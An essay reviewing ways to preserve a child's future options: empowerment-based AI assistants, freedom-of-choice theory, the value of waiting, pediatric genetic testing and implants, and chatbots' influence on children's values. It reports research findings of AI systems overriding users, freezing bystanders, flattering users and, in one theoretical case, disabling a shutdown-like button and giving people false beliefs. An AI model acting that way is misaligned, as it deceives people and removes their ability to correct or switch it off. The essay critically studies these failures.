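Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses this example to introduce a measure of how prepared someone is for whatever she may later want to do. The measure doesn't require a list of her tastes. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005, partly to explain how animals act sensibly without working out how each action affects their survival.

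A person's empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between her actions and the state she later finds herself in:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S), \qquad I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

In this formula, A is her action or sequence of actions, and S is the state that follows. H(S) is the entropy of S, which measures in bits how uncertain we are about where she will end up. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what she did, so the difference is how much we learn about the outcome from knowing her actions. We take the maximum over every way she might choose her actions, so empowerment depends on what she could do rather than what she usually does.

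In a deterministic world, each action leads to exactly one state. H(S | A) is then zero, which leaves only H(S) to maximise. Entropy is highest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and she can make them so by picking her actions suitably. For N equally likely states, the entropy is the logarithm of N, so

$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 N$$

and each doubling of the number of reachable states adds one bit. The earliest demonstration used a maze, in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. Five moves in a row give 3,125 possible sequences, but on open ground they lead to only 61 different squares, which makes about 5.9 bits. At the end of a long corridor, they lead to six squares, or about 2.6 bits.

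Outcomes that the girl can't influence don't add to her empowerment. If a lottery assigns her to one of eight schools regardless of what she writes on the form, her empowerment is zero, even though she could end up at any of them. If she gets whichever school she asks for, it is three bits. Economists make a similar distinction. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, surveys ways of ranking a set of outcomes for someone who will choose from it, and separate ways for someone who doesn't know which outcome she will get.

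### The first option-preserving assistants

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), added a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The original reward covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight on empowerment. The first test used a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. For comparison, another assistant tried to infer the goal from the person's moves.

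With four blocks around a person in the middle of the grid, goal inference worked best when the assistant had two goals to consider and one was correct. The person then always reached the goal, in an average of 2.6 steps. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. The assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded in all 100 trials but took longer, averaging 4.8 steps.

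Goal inference often failed because the assistant put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence of the goal. An assistant could obstruct a child in a similar way, because what she will care about at twenty-five may be something no one has considered.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 adults to play a difficult video game in which they had to land a spacecraft, with a "copilot" that could adjust their controls but didn't know the landing site. Empowerment itself takes too long to compute for this, so the researchers instead simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the endpoints spread. The players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the empowerment term. The players also found that this copilot made parts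 of the game easier. They rated their own control higher too, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

When the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot overrode the player and kept the spacecraft hovering, presumably because it could still go almost anywhere from the air and landing would end its journey.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching, without a simulator. They tried three measures of how much choice another agent, the "leader", has:

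- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach within a given number of steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of where the leader will probably be after those steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

In one test, a door between the leader and an apple stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to do this if it looked far enough ahead, but not if it looked only a step or so ahead. In a game where two agents had to cooperate to collect apples, the helper did about as well as one that received a reward for each apple. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward, perhaps because they got feedback at every step from how much choice the leader had, rather than only when it was caught.

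The helper did worse when the apple was at the end of a dead-end passage. When it looked only a short way ahead, it stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have had fewer places to go once inside. In the experiment, the helper stopped doing this when it looked further ahead.

Entropic and immediate choice have another drawback when applied to children, because both depend on what the leader is likely to do. A girl who practises the violin every afternoon because she loves it is easy to predict, so she scores low on immediate choice. An assistant could raise her score by making her less sure of what she wanted. That could not happen in these experiments, because Franzmeyer and colleagues fixed the leader's behaviour before they trained the helper. None of this early work tested how years of such help affect someone's values.

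### Eight music colleges or four different careers

Suppose that at eighteen, one plan gives the girl a choice of eight very similar music colleges, while another lets her study music, play football, train as a nurse or become a carpenter. If each option counts as a separate state, the first plan gives her three bits of empowerment and the second only two, but few people would say that the first leaves her freer.

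It is tempting to blame this on a crude measure, but there is a serious argument for counting. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible conditions force anyone who accepts them to rank sets by size alone:

1. Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
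3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

The first condition implies that a set with only the violin offers the same freedom as a set with only football. If the viola is added to both, the third condition implies that violin and viola together offer the same freedom as football and viola together. Repeating such steps shows that all sets of the same size offer the same freedom, and the second condition then implies that larger sets offer more.

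The third condition looks like the one to give up. A place to study the viola adds less for someone who can already study the violin than for someone who can only play football, so its contribution depends on what else is in the set. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compared counting with a criterion based on the range that a set of options covers. Eight similar colleges cover a small range, so this criterion deals with the example. But someone then has to say which differences between options matter. A violinist may think a conservatoire for early music is very different from one for jazz, while a footballer would see little difference between them.

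Kreps's formula handles this better. The extra colleges add little to V because no likely taste would make her value one of them much more than the rest. But this works only because the list of tastes already reflects a judgment about what she might care about.

Such judgments enter empowerment in practice when designers decide what counts as a separate state, even though the method seems to avoid them. Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that controls several doors, two of which lead to the same place, so opening both is no better than opening one. It is harder to tell whether two paths in life lead to the same place. A career in music is one state if the designer describes the girl's future by occupation, but hundreds if the designer describes it by employer.

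Millum objected to the strong reading of a child's right to an open future, which requires adults to preserve every feasible option, partly because Feinberg gave no standard for identifying the important ones. Counting options doesn't provide that standard either, and the problem may be harder to notice in software. Parents can argue with a philosopher about whether music lessons are a "key option", but they won't normally see how a planning assistant divides up the possible futures.

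### Options that take years to build

Mastering an instrument closes off options because practice takes time from other activities. Salge and colleagues warn that a system which maximises empowerment will not seek a goal that leaves the agent with little empowerment, however much someone wants it. A life in an orchestra may be such a goal. An assistant that kept a girl sampling activities until she was eighteen to preserve her options would resemble the copilot that never let the player land.

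Kreps's formula is more favourable to commitment than a plain count of options, because it includes how good each option is. Suppose splitting her time would leave the girl a middling musician and a middling footballer. A music lover would rate the middling musician's life at 5, a football lover would rate the middling footballer's life at 4, and neither would want the other's life. With equal chances, the two half-developed options are together worth 4.5, less than the 5.5 for the music place alone. So even a parent with no idea which taste she will have could reasonably choose eight years of violin.

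Practicing the violin might also raise the count if the designer described states finely enough. Someone who plays well can perform thousands of pieces that a beginner can't, so if the designer treated each piece as a separate state, practice would make her far more empowered by this measure. This isn't reassuring, because the same skill can count as a loss or a gain depending on how the designer describes the states.

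The formula can't explain why somebody might want fewer options, though. A twelve-year-old may ask her father to take her phone away while she practises, because she knows she would look at it. She prefers the smaller set, which violates Kreps's assumption that more options never hurt. People who commit to a religion, a marriage or a career often want to limit their options too, and an assistant that kept reopening those decisions would not be helping them.

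### One person's options and another's

Most of this early work involved an assistant helping one person. But the members of a family often share one car. If an assistant books the girl into lessons across town every Saturday, her brother may have no way to get to football.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids, each containing an assistant, the user it served and a bystander. The researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help with the goal it inferred the user had. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander had less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random, with 100 grids in each row.

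| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives was not statistically significant in the first two rows, but it became large when the assistant could do more. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the way. The empowerment calculation already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so an assistant using it gained less by freezing the bystander.

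Some bystanders lost out through neglect. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it never helped the user. This counts as a loss because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. It would not count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, so the choice of baseline matters here as much as it did for changes in preferences.

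Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the user's and the bystander's empowerment together, with equal weight. In 106 layouts where serving the user alone had harmed the bystander, this joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They acknowledge that no weighting is obviously correct.

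Giving each person a separate assistant might not help a child much. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated two mechanically linked agents, each of which maximised its own empowerment. The agents cooperated when they were about equally strong, but otherwise the stronger one came to dominate. A simulation of linked pendulums is limited evidence about families, but a ten-year-old is usually the weaker party in disputes over the household's time and money.

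Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, set out an objective for a whole population. It scores each person's power by how well she could achieve many possible goals, without estimating which of them she has:

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

C<sub>g</sub> is the probability that person h would achieve goal g if she pursued it, discounted for delay. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2, so that a goal she would certainly achieve immediately counts as 1 and one she would achieve half the time counts as a quarter. Eight goals of the first kind again give three bits.

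Unlike ordinary empowerment, this score accounts for people's mistakes. Having more options gives a person more goals to choose from but also makes her more likely to pick something she didn't want. With ζ at 2, the best number of options is about e<sup>β</sup> − 1, where β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. This is about two options when β is 1, six when it is 2 and nineteen when it is 3. An assistant maximizing this score would therefore offer a small child few options and add more as she got better at choosing, which fits the principle in children's rights law that a child's say should grow with her ability to decide. But the score depends only on how achievable the goals are, not on what they are, so it counts eight nearly identical goals as eight and doesn't help the assistant decide which two options to offer a five-year-old.

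To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to whoever has least power:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

When ξ is 1, a brother and sister with three bits each together score 2. If she has five bits and he has one, they score only about 0.9, although the total is the same. If two people have one bit each, no gain to one can make up for the other losing their last bit. When ξ is 2, even unlimited gains to three other people would not make up for that loss.

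This improves on a maximally open future for a single child. When Shamina moved for a better job, her son lost his music lessons, and under the strong reading only his loss counted. Suppose the job raises her options from 3 bits to 4 and lowers his from 4 to 3.9. P then rises from about 2.4 to 2.9, so the move is acceptable. If he had lost most of his options, P would have fallen.

Each additional person with limited power makes the sum in the formula larger and P smaller. P is 3 for one person with three bits of power, but 2 for two people with three bits each. A system that used P to compare futures with different numbers of people would therefore count every birth as a loss. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics in very large settings, and this seems to be one of them.

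The paper derives the objective from axioms and works through small theoretical cases, leaving experiments for a later paper. In one case, the assistant would usually let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because she would then permanently lose its help. The paper also suggests that such a system might sometimes give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them coordinate. Parents who decided to remove an assistant from their daughter's life would not want it to disable the button or give the family false beliefs about each other.

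### When options shape tastes

In Kreps's formula, the probabilities of the tastes don't depend on the set of options. This assumption is reasonable for a diner choosing between restaurants, but not for a child, who will spend years with the options her parents choose.

Suppose the music school would leave only the music place open at eighteen but give the girl a 95% chance of loving music by then. The local school would leave both places open, and she would be equally likely to have either taste. The music school now scores 9.55 and the local school 9. With fixed tastes, the single option was worth 3.5 less than the pair, but it scores higher once the school also makes her likely to want it. A plan can therefore score well by both closing off options and removing the wish for them, much as an assistant could score well by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

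We could assign equal chances to both tastes whichever school she attends. The local school then wins again, by 9 to 5.5. But this gives half the weight at the music school to a love of football that she would almost certainly not develop there. It is also hard to justify using equal chances rather than, say, the chances she would have had at some third school.

Empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's measure avoid this problem because they don't depend on what a person prefers. An assistant gains nothing by making the girl easier to please, so these objectives lack the incentive to influence her preferences that undermined most of the earlier ones. This is probably the best argument for them. However, they give her little protection if something other than the assistant shapes her tastes. A company could advertise one option to her for eight years, and her score would stay the same as long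 as she could still choose the others. Millum raised the same difficulty for the right to an open future.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way in which the system starts without information about people's goals and gradually gives more weight to those they seem to have. This would make the assistant more useful to an adult with settled aims, but with a child it would bring back the influence incentive, because the assistant could raise its score by steering her towards goals that are easy to achieve.

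They also mention using power as a limit, so that a system may pursue another aim only if people's power does not fall. For a child, a limit on the total would be too strict, since growing up always closes some options, and the total would still depend on how someone described the options. A limit that covered only a few widely useful abilities, such as reading, managing money and getting on with other people, would be easier to defend. Both plans for the ten-year-old would satisfy it. An assistant could still tell her parents which options each plan would close and roughly when, for instance that she could join a football team at fourteen, but that by then it would probably be too late to become a professional violinist.

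## When should a decision wait until the person can make it?

Parents can protect a child's options by leaving a decision until she can make it herself. If the ten-year-old's parents don't have her ears pierced, she can decide at sixteen, and nobody has to guess her tastes or count her possible futures. But some choices get worse or disappear while a family waits, so parents need a way to judge when waiting is worth the loss.

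### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists developed a method for judging when decisions about land should wait. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a wilderness that people could develop now or later but could not restore afterwards. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who compare only average costs and benefits will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they leave out the value of what they could have learned by waiting. Economists call this quasi-option value.

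The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses a forest to show why waiting can be valuable. The owner knows what crops would earn on the land but not what the forest is worth standing. If she waits to find out, clearing it will be worth 140 in total whatever she learns, while keeping it will be worth 320 if the forest turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it turns out to be worth little. She can then keep it in the first case and clear it in the second, a choice she would lose by clearing it at the start. Waiting is worthwhile only if she can learn something in the meantime.

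Now suppose that adults are considering something permanent for a child. It is worth +10 if the adult she becomes would welcome it, which has a probability of 0.7, and −15 if she would not. Acting now is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 15 = 2.5$$

If they wait until she can answer for herself, the benefit falls to 8, but they avoid the loss because they go ahead only if she says yes. Waiting is therefore worth

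$$0.7 \times 8 = 5.6$$

Delay causes an average loss of 1.4 but prevents an average loss of 4.5, so the net gain from waiting is 3.1. Economists have used similar names for the 4.5 and the 3.1. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning for someone who has waited (4.5 here) from the net value of waiting (3.1).

Some benefits are only available in childhood. If delay would reduce the benefit to 3, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and acting now is better. With these numbers, waiting is better as long as the later benefit stays above about 3.6.

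The answer also depends heavily on the 0.7 probability that she would approve. If waiting reduced the benefit only to 8 but the adults were 90% sure of her approval, acting now would have the higher expected value, 7.5 compared with 7.2. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered less than getting the ordinary valuations right, and the same may well be true of decisions about children.

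### When the act changes the answer

Clearing a forest doesn't change how valuable it would have been. The calculation for the child likewise assumes that the adults' acting doesn't change her 0.7 chance of approving. If it does, the calculation fails.

Suppose growing up with the result would raise her chance of approving to 0.95. Acting now would then score 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 15 = 8.75, compared with 5.6 for waiting. The whole improvement comes from turning her into someone who approves, as when a recommender turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Waiting isn't neutral either, because her answer at eighteen will partly reflect how she spent the years in between.

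So the calculation is most useful when the act would hardly affect her later opinion of it. That is probably true of ear piercing, but clearly not of eight years at a music school.

### Genetic tests for adult diseases

Predictive genetic testing is close to the ideal case for waiting. A test can show whether a healthy child carries the gene for a disease that usually begins in adulthood, such as Huntington's disease. Once she knows the result, she cannot unlearn it. The test will work just as well when she is eighteen, so if doctors can do nothing for her before then, she loses very little by waiting.

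Professional bodies largely agree on postponing genetic tests for adult-onset conditions. The *Human Genetics Society of Australasia Position Statement* (Vears, McLean and colleagues, 2024) recommends waiting until the young person can make her own informed decision, even for hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, where carriers can take precautions as adults. The American National Society of Genetic Counselors (2017), which revised its position in 2025, generally discourages such tests in children without symptoms but considers them sometimes appropriate. *Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* (2025) also favours waiting, on the basis of a child's right not to know, which it treats as part of her right to an open future.

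The advice changes when a child could miss useful treatment by waiting. Children who inherit very high cholesterol can benefit from statins from the age of eight, and those with familial adenomatous polyposis, which causes bowel cancer, need timely monitoring and surgery. The European society considers testing good care in such cases and holds that parents who refuse it violate the child's right to know and to adequate care.

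Evidence that early testing causes psychological harm is limited. Vears and colleagues report that few studies exist, and that most of those found short-term anxiety and depression to be infrequent. Children who test positive or have an affected parent may be at greater risk. The main reason to wait is therefore to leave the child free to choose, as an adult, not to know, and waiting usually has few downsides. This seems to be enough reason to delay testing for Huntington's disease.

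The guidelines do allow exceptions. *Pediatric predictive testing to inform preimplantation genetic testing* mentions families in serious distress and families with specific plans to make. Such exceptions need care because they may mostly relieve the parents. Vears and colleagues advise parents to put the child's benefit first.

### Cochlear implants

A baby born deaf loses much more by waiting. A cochlear implant, an electronic device that stimulates the hearing nerve directly, works best when the brain is still learning to process sound. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of Rehabilitation Outcomes Following Pediatric Cochlear Implantation*, report a broad consensus in favour of implanting children with severe to profound deafness in both ears before they are a year old. The hearing system is most adaptable for about the first three and a half years, and much less so after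 seven. A woman deaf from birth can consent to an implant at eighteen, but she will probably benefit far less from it by then.

Hariz, Alkoheji and colleagues (2026) tested how many spoken words were understood by 103 Arabic-speaking children who had received cochlear implants before they were three and a half (*Receptive Vocabulary Outcomes in Children with Cochlear Implants*). Among those with no other developmental difficulties, 3 of the 40 whose implants were switched on by age two scored below the normal range, compared with about half of those who started later. The later group was small, two of the researchers worked for an implant maker, and families who get implants early may differ in other ways. Still, the result fits the larger body of research that Wang and colleagues review.

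An implant can rule out an option too. In April 2026 the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first gene therapy for inherited deafness, for people with two faulty copies of a gene called OTOF. Hearing improved in 16 of the 20 patients whose results the agency could assess. The approval excludes any ear that already has an implant because, according to Live Science's *'A landmark moment for the field'*, fitting the device damages the inner ear and the therapy would be unlikely to work there.

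Parents who chose implants for both ears of such a baby in 2024 therefore ruled out a treatment that arrived two years later. They could have left one ear without an implant, but Wang and colleagues report that children do better with two implants than with one. This form of deafness affects only about 50 newborns a year in the United States, and most other parents of deaf babies have no approved gene therapy to wait for. Even for the affected families, waiting several years for a treatment that might never have come could have left their child with much less spoken language.

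The girl's later approval can't settle the matter, since she may well be glad of whichever choice her parents made. But she will need a fluent language either way, and both speech and sign language have to be learned early. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Position Paper on Access to National Sign Languages as a Health Need* argues that deaf children suffer lasting harm when services provide implants and speech therapy but exclude signing, and that learning to sign late does not repair the damage. This matters even to parents who are sure they want an implant, because Wang and colleagues estimate that about 40% of children who receive one have conditions that make the results especially hard to predict. By the time it is clear that a child is not learning to speak, she may have missed the best years for learning to sign.

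Specialists still disagree about how much signing should accompany speech therapy, and Hariz and colleagues measured only spoken vocabulary. But a child who learns to sign can still have an implant, so parents who are undecided about the operation have a good reason to start signing immediately.

### Handing decisions over by degrees

Children's rights law gives a child a growing say in decisions before she becomes an adult, so the choice is not only between deciding for her now and waiting until then. Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, requires states to respect parents' role in guiding a child in a way that fits her "evolving capacities". As she becomes more able to exercise her rights herself, her parents should direct her less. Article 12 gives every child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters that affect her, and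 requires adults to give those views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child".

In medicine, this has led doctors and researchers to seek a child's assent, meaning her agreement to something an adult must also authorise. *Pediatric reporting of genomic results study (PROGRESS)* describes an American research project that stores DNA samples and has enrolled minors since 2012. A parent or guardian must consent, and children aged 7 to 17 must also assent.

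In most of Australia, someone under eighteen may make her own medical decision if she has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to understand fully what the treatment involves. Lawyers call this Gillick competence, after an English case. It depends on the decision as well as the child, so a fourteen-year-old might be able to consent to having a tooth filled but not to a test for Huntington's disease.

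Consulting a child earlier can rescue a decision that would otherwise have to be made without her. In the example with the closing window, acting now was worth 2.5 and waiting until eighteen was worth 2.1. Suppose that the benefit would still be 6 if she decided at twelve. If her answer at twelve always matched her adult view, waiting until then would be worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, better than either alternative. If it matched only 80% of the time, some of the loss would return:

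$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 6 - 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 15 = 2.46$$

That is slightly worse than acting now. So a twelve-year-old's answer doesn't have to be perfect to be worth waiting for, but in this example it has to be a fairly good guide to what she will think later. The decision also affects her life at twelve, which is a reason to listen to her that the calculation leaves out.

Adults can prepare a child for a decision long before she makes it. Vears and colleagues encourage parents to talk to children about a genetic condition in the family whether or not the children are tested. They also recommend letting a child see the counsellor alone for part of each session. A girl might learn at eight that her grandmother's illness runs in the family, ask her own questions at thirteen, and decide at eighteen whether to be tested.

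Asking for assent is a pretence if a refusal would change nothing. If a child must have an operation, it is more honest to tell her so and ask about the things she can still affect, such as when it happens and who stays with her. An AI assistant makes the same pretence if it asks a girl for her opinion of a timetable it has already sent to the school.

### Penalties for irreversible side effects

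Machine-learning researchers have studied irreversible acts as a problem of side effects. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because its reward includes no penalty for breaking things. Around 2018, several groups tried to prevent this with a general penalty for side effects, so that designers would not have to list everything worth protecting.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability. It penalises a system for making possible states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been:

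$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the current state, s′<sub>t</sub> is the state used for comparison, and R measures how easily the system could get from one state to another. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it gets a large penalty, while moving the vase to a shelf gets a small one at most.

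Krakovna and colleagues had trouble choosing the comparison state. If it is the starting state, the system has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes that other people want. In one of their test worlds, the system could take a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it. A system that protected a child in this way would try to stop her growing up. If the comparison state is instead what would have happened had the system never acted, a robot might save a vase from falling off a belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back to restore the outcome expected without its help. The researchers therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that moment.

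In 2019 Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility preservation, which gives the system a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that makes it more or less able to achieve them. Penalising gains discourages the system from acquiring power. The following year, Turner and colleagues showed that the method could reduce side effects in a more complex game using a single randomly generated goal. Krakovna's group tried rewarding a system for remaining able to carry out tasks it might receive later. Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues later took account of what other agents in the environment would still be able to do. The assistants that maximise a person's empowerment belong to the same broad family of methods.

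The early penalties would be poor guides to acting for a child. They measure what the system could still bring about, which may differ from what the child could do herself. They also treat doing nothing as harmless. If the system does nothing while a deaf baby's chance to learn a language passes, a penalty that compares each action with inaction will be zero. Quasi-option value handles this case better because it includes what the child could lose by waiting. But someone has to estimate how much she would gain or lose, and these researchers were trying to avoid that judgment.

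### Sorting decisions for the ten-year-old

The assistant that plans the girl's schooling could start by separating the family's decisions that can wait from the few that should not. If she reads badly or can't see the board, she needs help this term, because the delay would harm her and almost any adult she might become would want her to have had that help. The assistant should tell her parents this plainly, even if they asked only about the violin.

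The family can make some other decisions easy to reverse. Their daughter could borrow a violin for a term and keep her place in the football club. They can't postpone the choice of school, because she has to go somewhere in September, but the assistant can find out how hard it would be to move her later in each direction. It may be easy to leave the music school at twelve and nearly impossible to enter it then, which is a reason to try it first. But two years there will also change what she wants, and she and her best friend may no longer be close by the time she comes back. No calculation can settle this for the parents, so the assistant should set out both considerations and not rank the schools by a single score. It should also set a date to review the decision.

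Some questions are for the girl to answer, such as whether she would rather draw or play football on Saturdays, and whether she wants to keep playing the violin after the term ends. Her answer about Saturdays can decide the matter. Her parents may reasonably ask her to finish the term before she gives up the violin, but they should tell her beforehand that she will then be free to stop.

The other decisions can wait. While she is ten, nobody needs to decide whether she will be a professional musician, what she will believe about God, or whether she will take a genetic test for a disease that begins in middle age. Nor does anyone need to post videos of her playing under her full name, since she may be unable to remove them later. If her parents ask the assistant for a plan that covers these things, it can tell them that she will be able to decide for herself and loses little by waiting.

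## How do AI companions and assistants affect children's values, and what limits have been set?

Parents can leave some decisions until their daughter is old enough to make them, but her values keep developing in the meantime. Much of that development happens through ordinary conversation. She learns what to admire from her grandmother's stories, a teacher's praise and what her friends find ridiculous. Children now have some of these conversations with chatbots, and researchers know far more about how often this happens than about how it affects children's values.

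### What children talk to chatbots about

The newest British figures come from Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). The communications regulator surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 81% of online children had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of these users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of young users used one daily, but it gives the 81% figure only for ages 11 to 17.

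Estimates of how many children use AI companions depend heavily on what counts as a companion. In the Australian survey by Herbert and colleagues, which asked about products marketed as companions, only 8% of children had used one. *Intimate functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports that most teenagers have used a companion, overwhelmingly ChatGPT, which they use as a confidant. Herbert and colleagues also note that assistants and companions are becoming harder to tell apart, since both now remember users and adapt to them, so a product's label is a poor guide to the kind of conversation a child has with it. Of the Australian children who had used an assistant or a companion, 54% had done so for personal or social reasons.

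LM Lamplighter (2026), an American local paper, reports on a survey of children and teenagers by Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. Of those who used AI, 49% had asked it for advice about future goals and decisions, and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it.

Parents both overestimate and underestimate their children's use of AI. In Common Sense Media's *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (2026), parents guessed that 33% of teenagers used AI for personal advice, when 18% did. Researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland held a workshop for children aged 10 to 12, many of whom called an AI system a friend. Only one parent had thought their child had any experience with AI.

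### Agreement that flatters

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Developers partly cause this by training models on users' ratings, which can reward models for influencing those users. A father in Axios' *How ChatGPT is joining family conversations* (2025) says ChatGPT sometimes tells his children what they want to hear.

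The clearest experiments involved adults. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots that flattered them or did not. Those who were flattered became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the chatbot.

Flattery could affect a child more than an adult, because she may not yet have a settled view. Suppose a girl is wondering whether it is wrong to eat meat and has heard one reason on each side. Each day she argues for one side, with a probability equal to that side's share of all the reasons she has heard, and the chatbot agrees and gives her one more reason for it. In this process, called a Pólya urn, the share of her reasons that favour vegetarianism is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, so there is a 60% chance that one side ends up with more than 70% of the reasons. If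 she had started with twenty reasons on each side, the chance would be about 1%.

The chatbot in this model amplifies whatever the girl happens to say early on about meat, with no preference of its own. This has a large effect on someone who has heard little about the subject, but hardly any on someone who has heard a lot. A real girl would also hear from people who disagree with her, such as a brother, so the effect on her would be weaker.

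Tests of real chatbots suggest that they can agree with users more as a conversation goes on. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) describes 180 test conversations that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, held with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The institute's researchers examined 1,800 replies and rated about one in thirty of those from mainstream systems as high-risk. Such replies became more likely later in conversations, and they tended to support conspiracy theories without calling for violence. Among the mainstream systems, companions did worse than general assistants.

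No children took part in those conversations, so the tests show how the systems reply but not how a twelve-year-old would react. They also show that a parent who tests a chatbot with one awkward question may learn little about how it replies late in a long conversation.

### Attachment

Children absorb values most readily from people they love, so attachment to a chatbot could give it unusual influence. In Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025), a British study, 35% of children who used chatbots said using one felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of vulnerable children who used them. One in eight users said they talked to chatbots because they had nobody else to speak to.

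A chatbot's design affects how strongly children become attached to it. It seems more like a friend if it makes small talk, talks about its own feelings and promises to always be there. Goldsmiths' *How do AI chatbots respond to children's emotional vulnerability?* describes a comparison of how several systems answered emotional questions from children. Some responded like tools and others like immersive companions.

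Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), as summarised by Children of the Digital Age, suggests that the way a child's relationship with a chatbot develops over time may be harmful, even if every message is acceptable. For example, a child might ask a chatbot to settle each quarrel with her friends and gradually stop discussing the quarrels with them. Researchers don't yet know how often this happens.

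AI toys bring such relationships to much younger children. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes a family whose children named their toy Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear and put it to bed beside their stuffed animals. Days later, one of the children mentioned something Gremmy had taught her. When the battery ran out, the toy told a five-year-old to find a charger, and he began searching the house without asking an adult.

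Today's AI toys are often too clumsy to hold a child's affection, a protection that better toys would remove. A Cambridge study found that they handled pretend play and emotions badly (Restin, 2026, *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*). In the University of Washington's *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), eight children began by asking AI toys friendly questions. After the toys repeatedly misunderstood them, the children called the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them in the ocean.

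Children may follow a machine's lead without being attached to it. In a 2018 experiment, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues asked children aged seven to nine which of several lines matched another in length. Children who answered alone were right 87% of the time, but this fell to 75% when they sat with three small robots that sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. About three quarters of their mistakes then matched the robots' answers. Adults in the same experiment resisted the robots. The task was about lines and the robots were simple, so this is only early evidence that children feel social pressure from machines.

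### Memory

An assistant with a long memory can keep treating a child as the person she used to be. Suppose a girl starts using one at ten, tells it she loves horses and is hopeless at maths, and changes her mind about both at thirteen. If she says about as much to it each year and it weighs everything equally, three quarters of its information about her at fourteen will date from before she changed her mind. It may go on explaining fractions with ponies, which is harmless, but it may also keep suggesting careers that need no maths.

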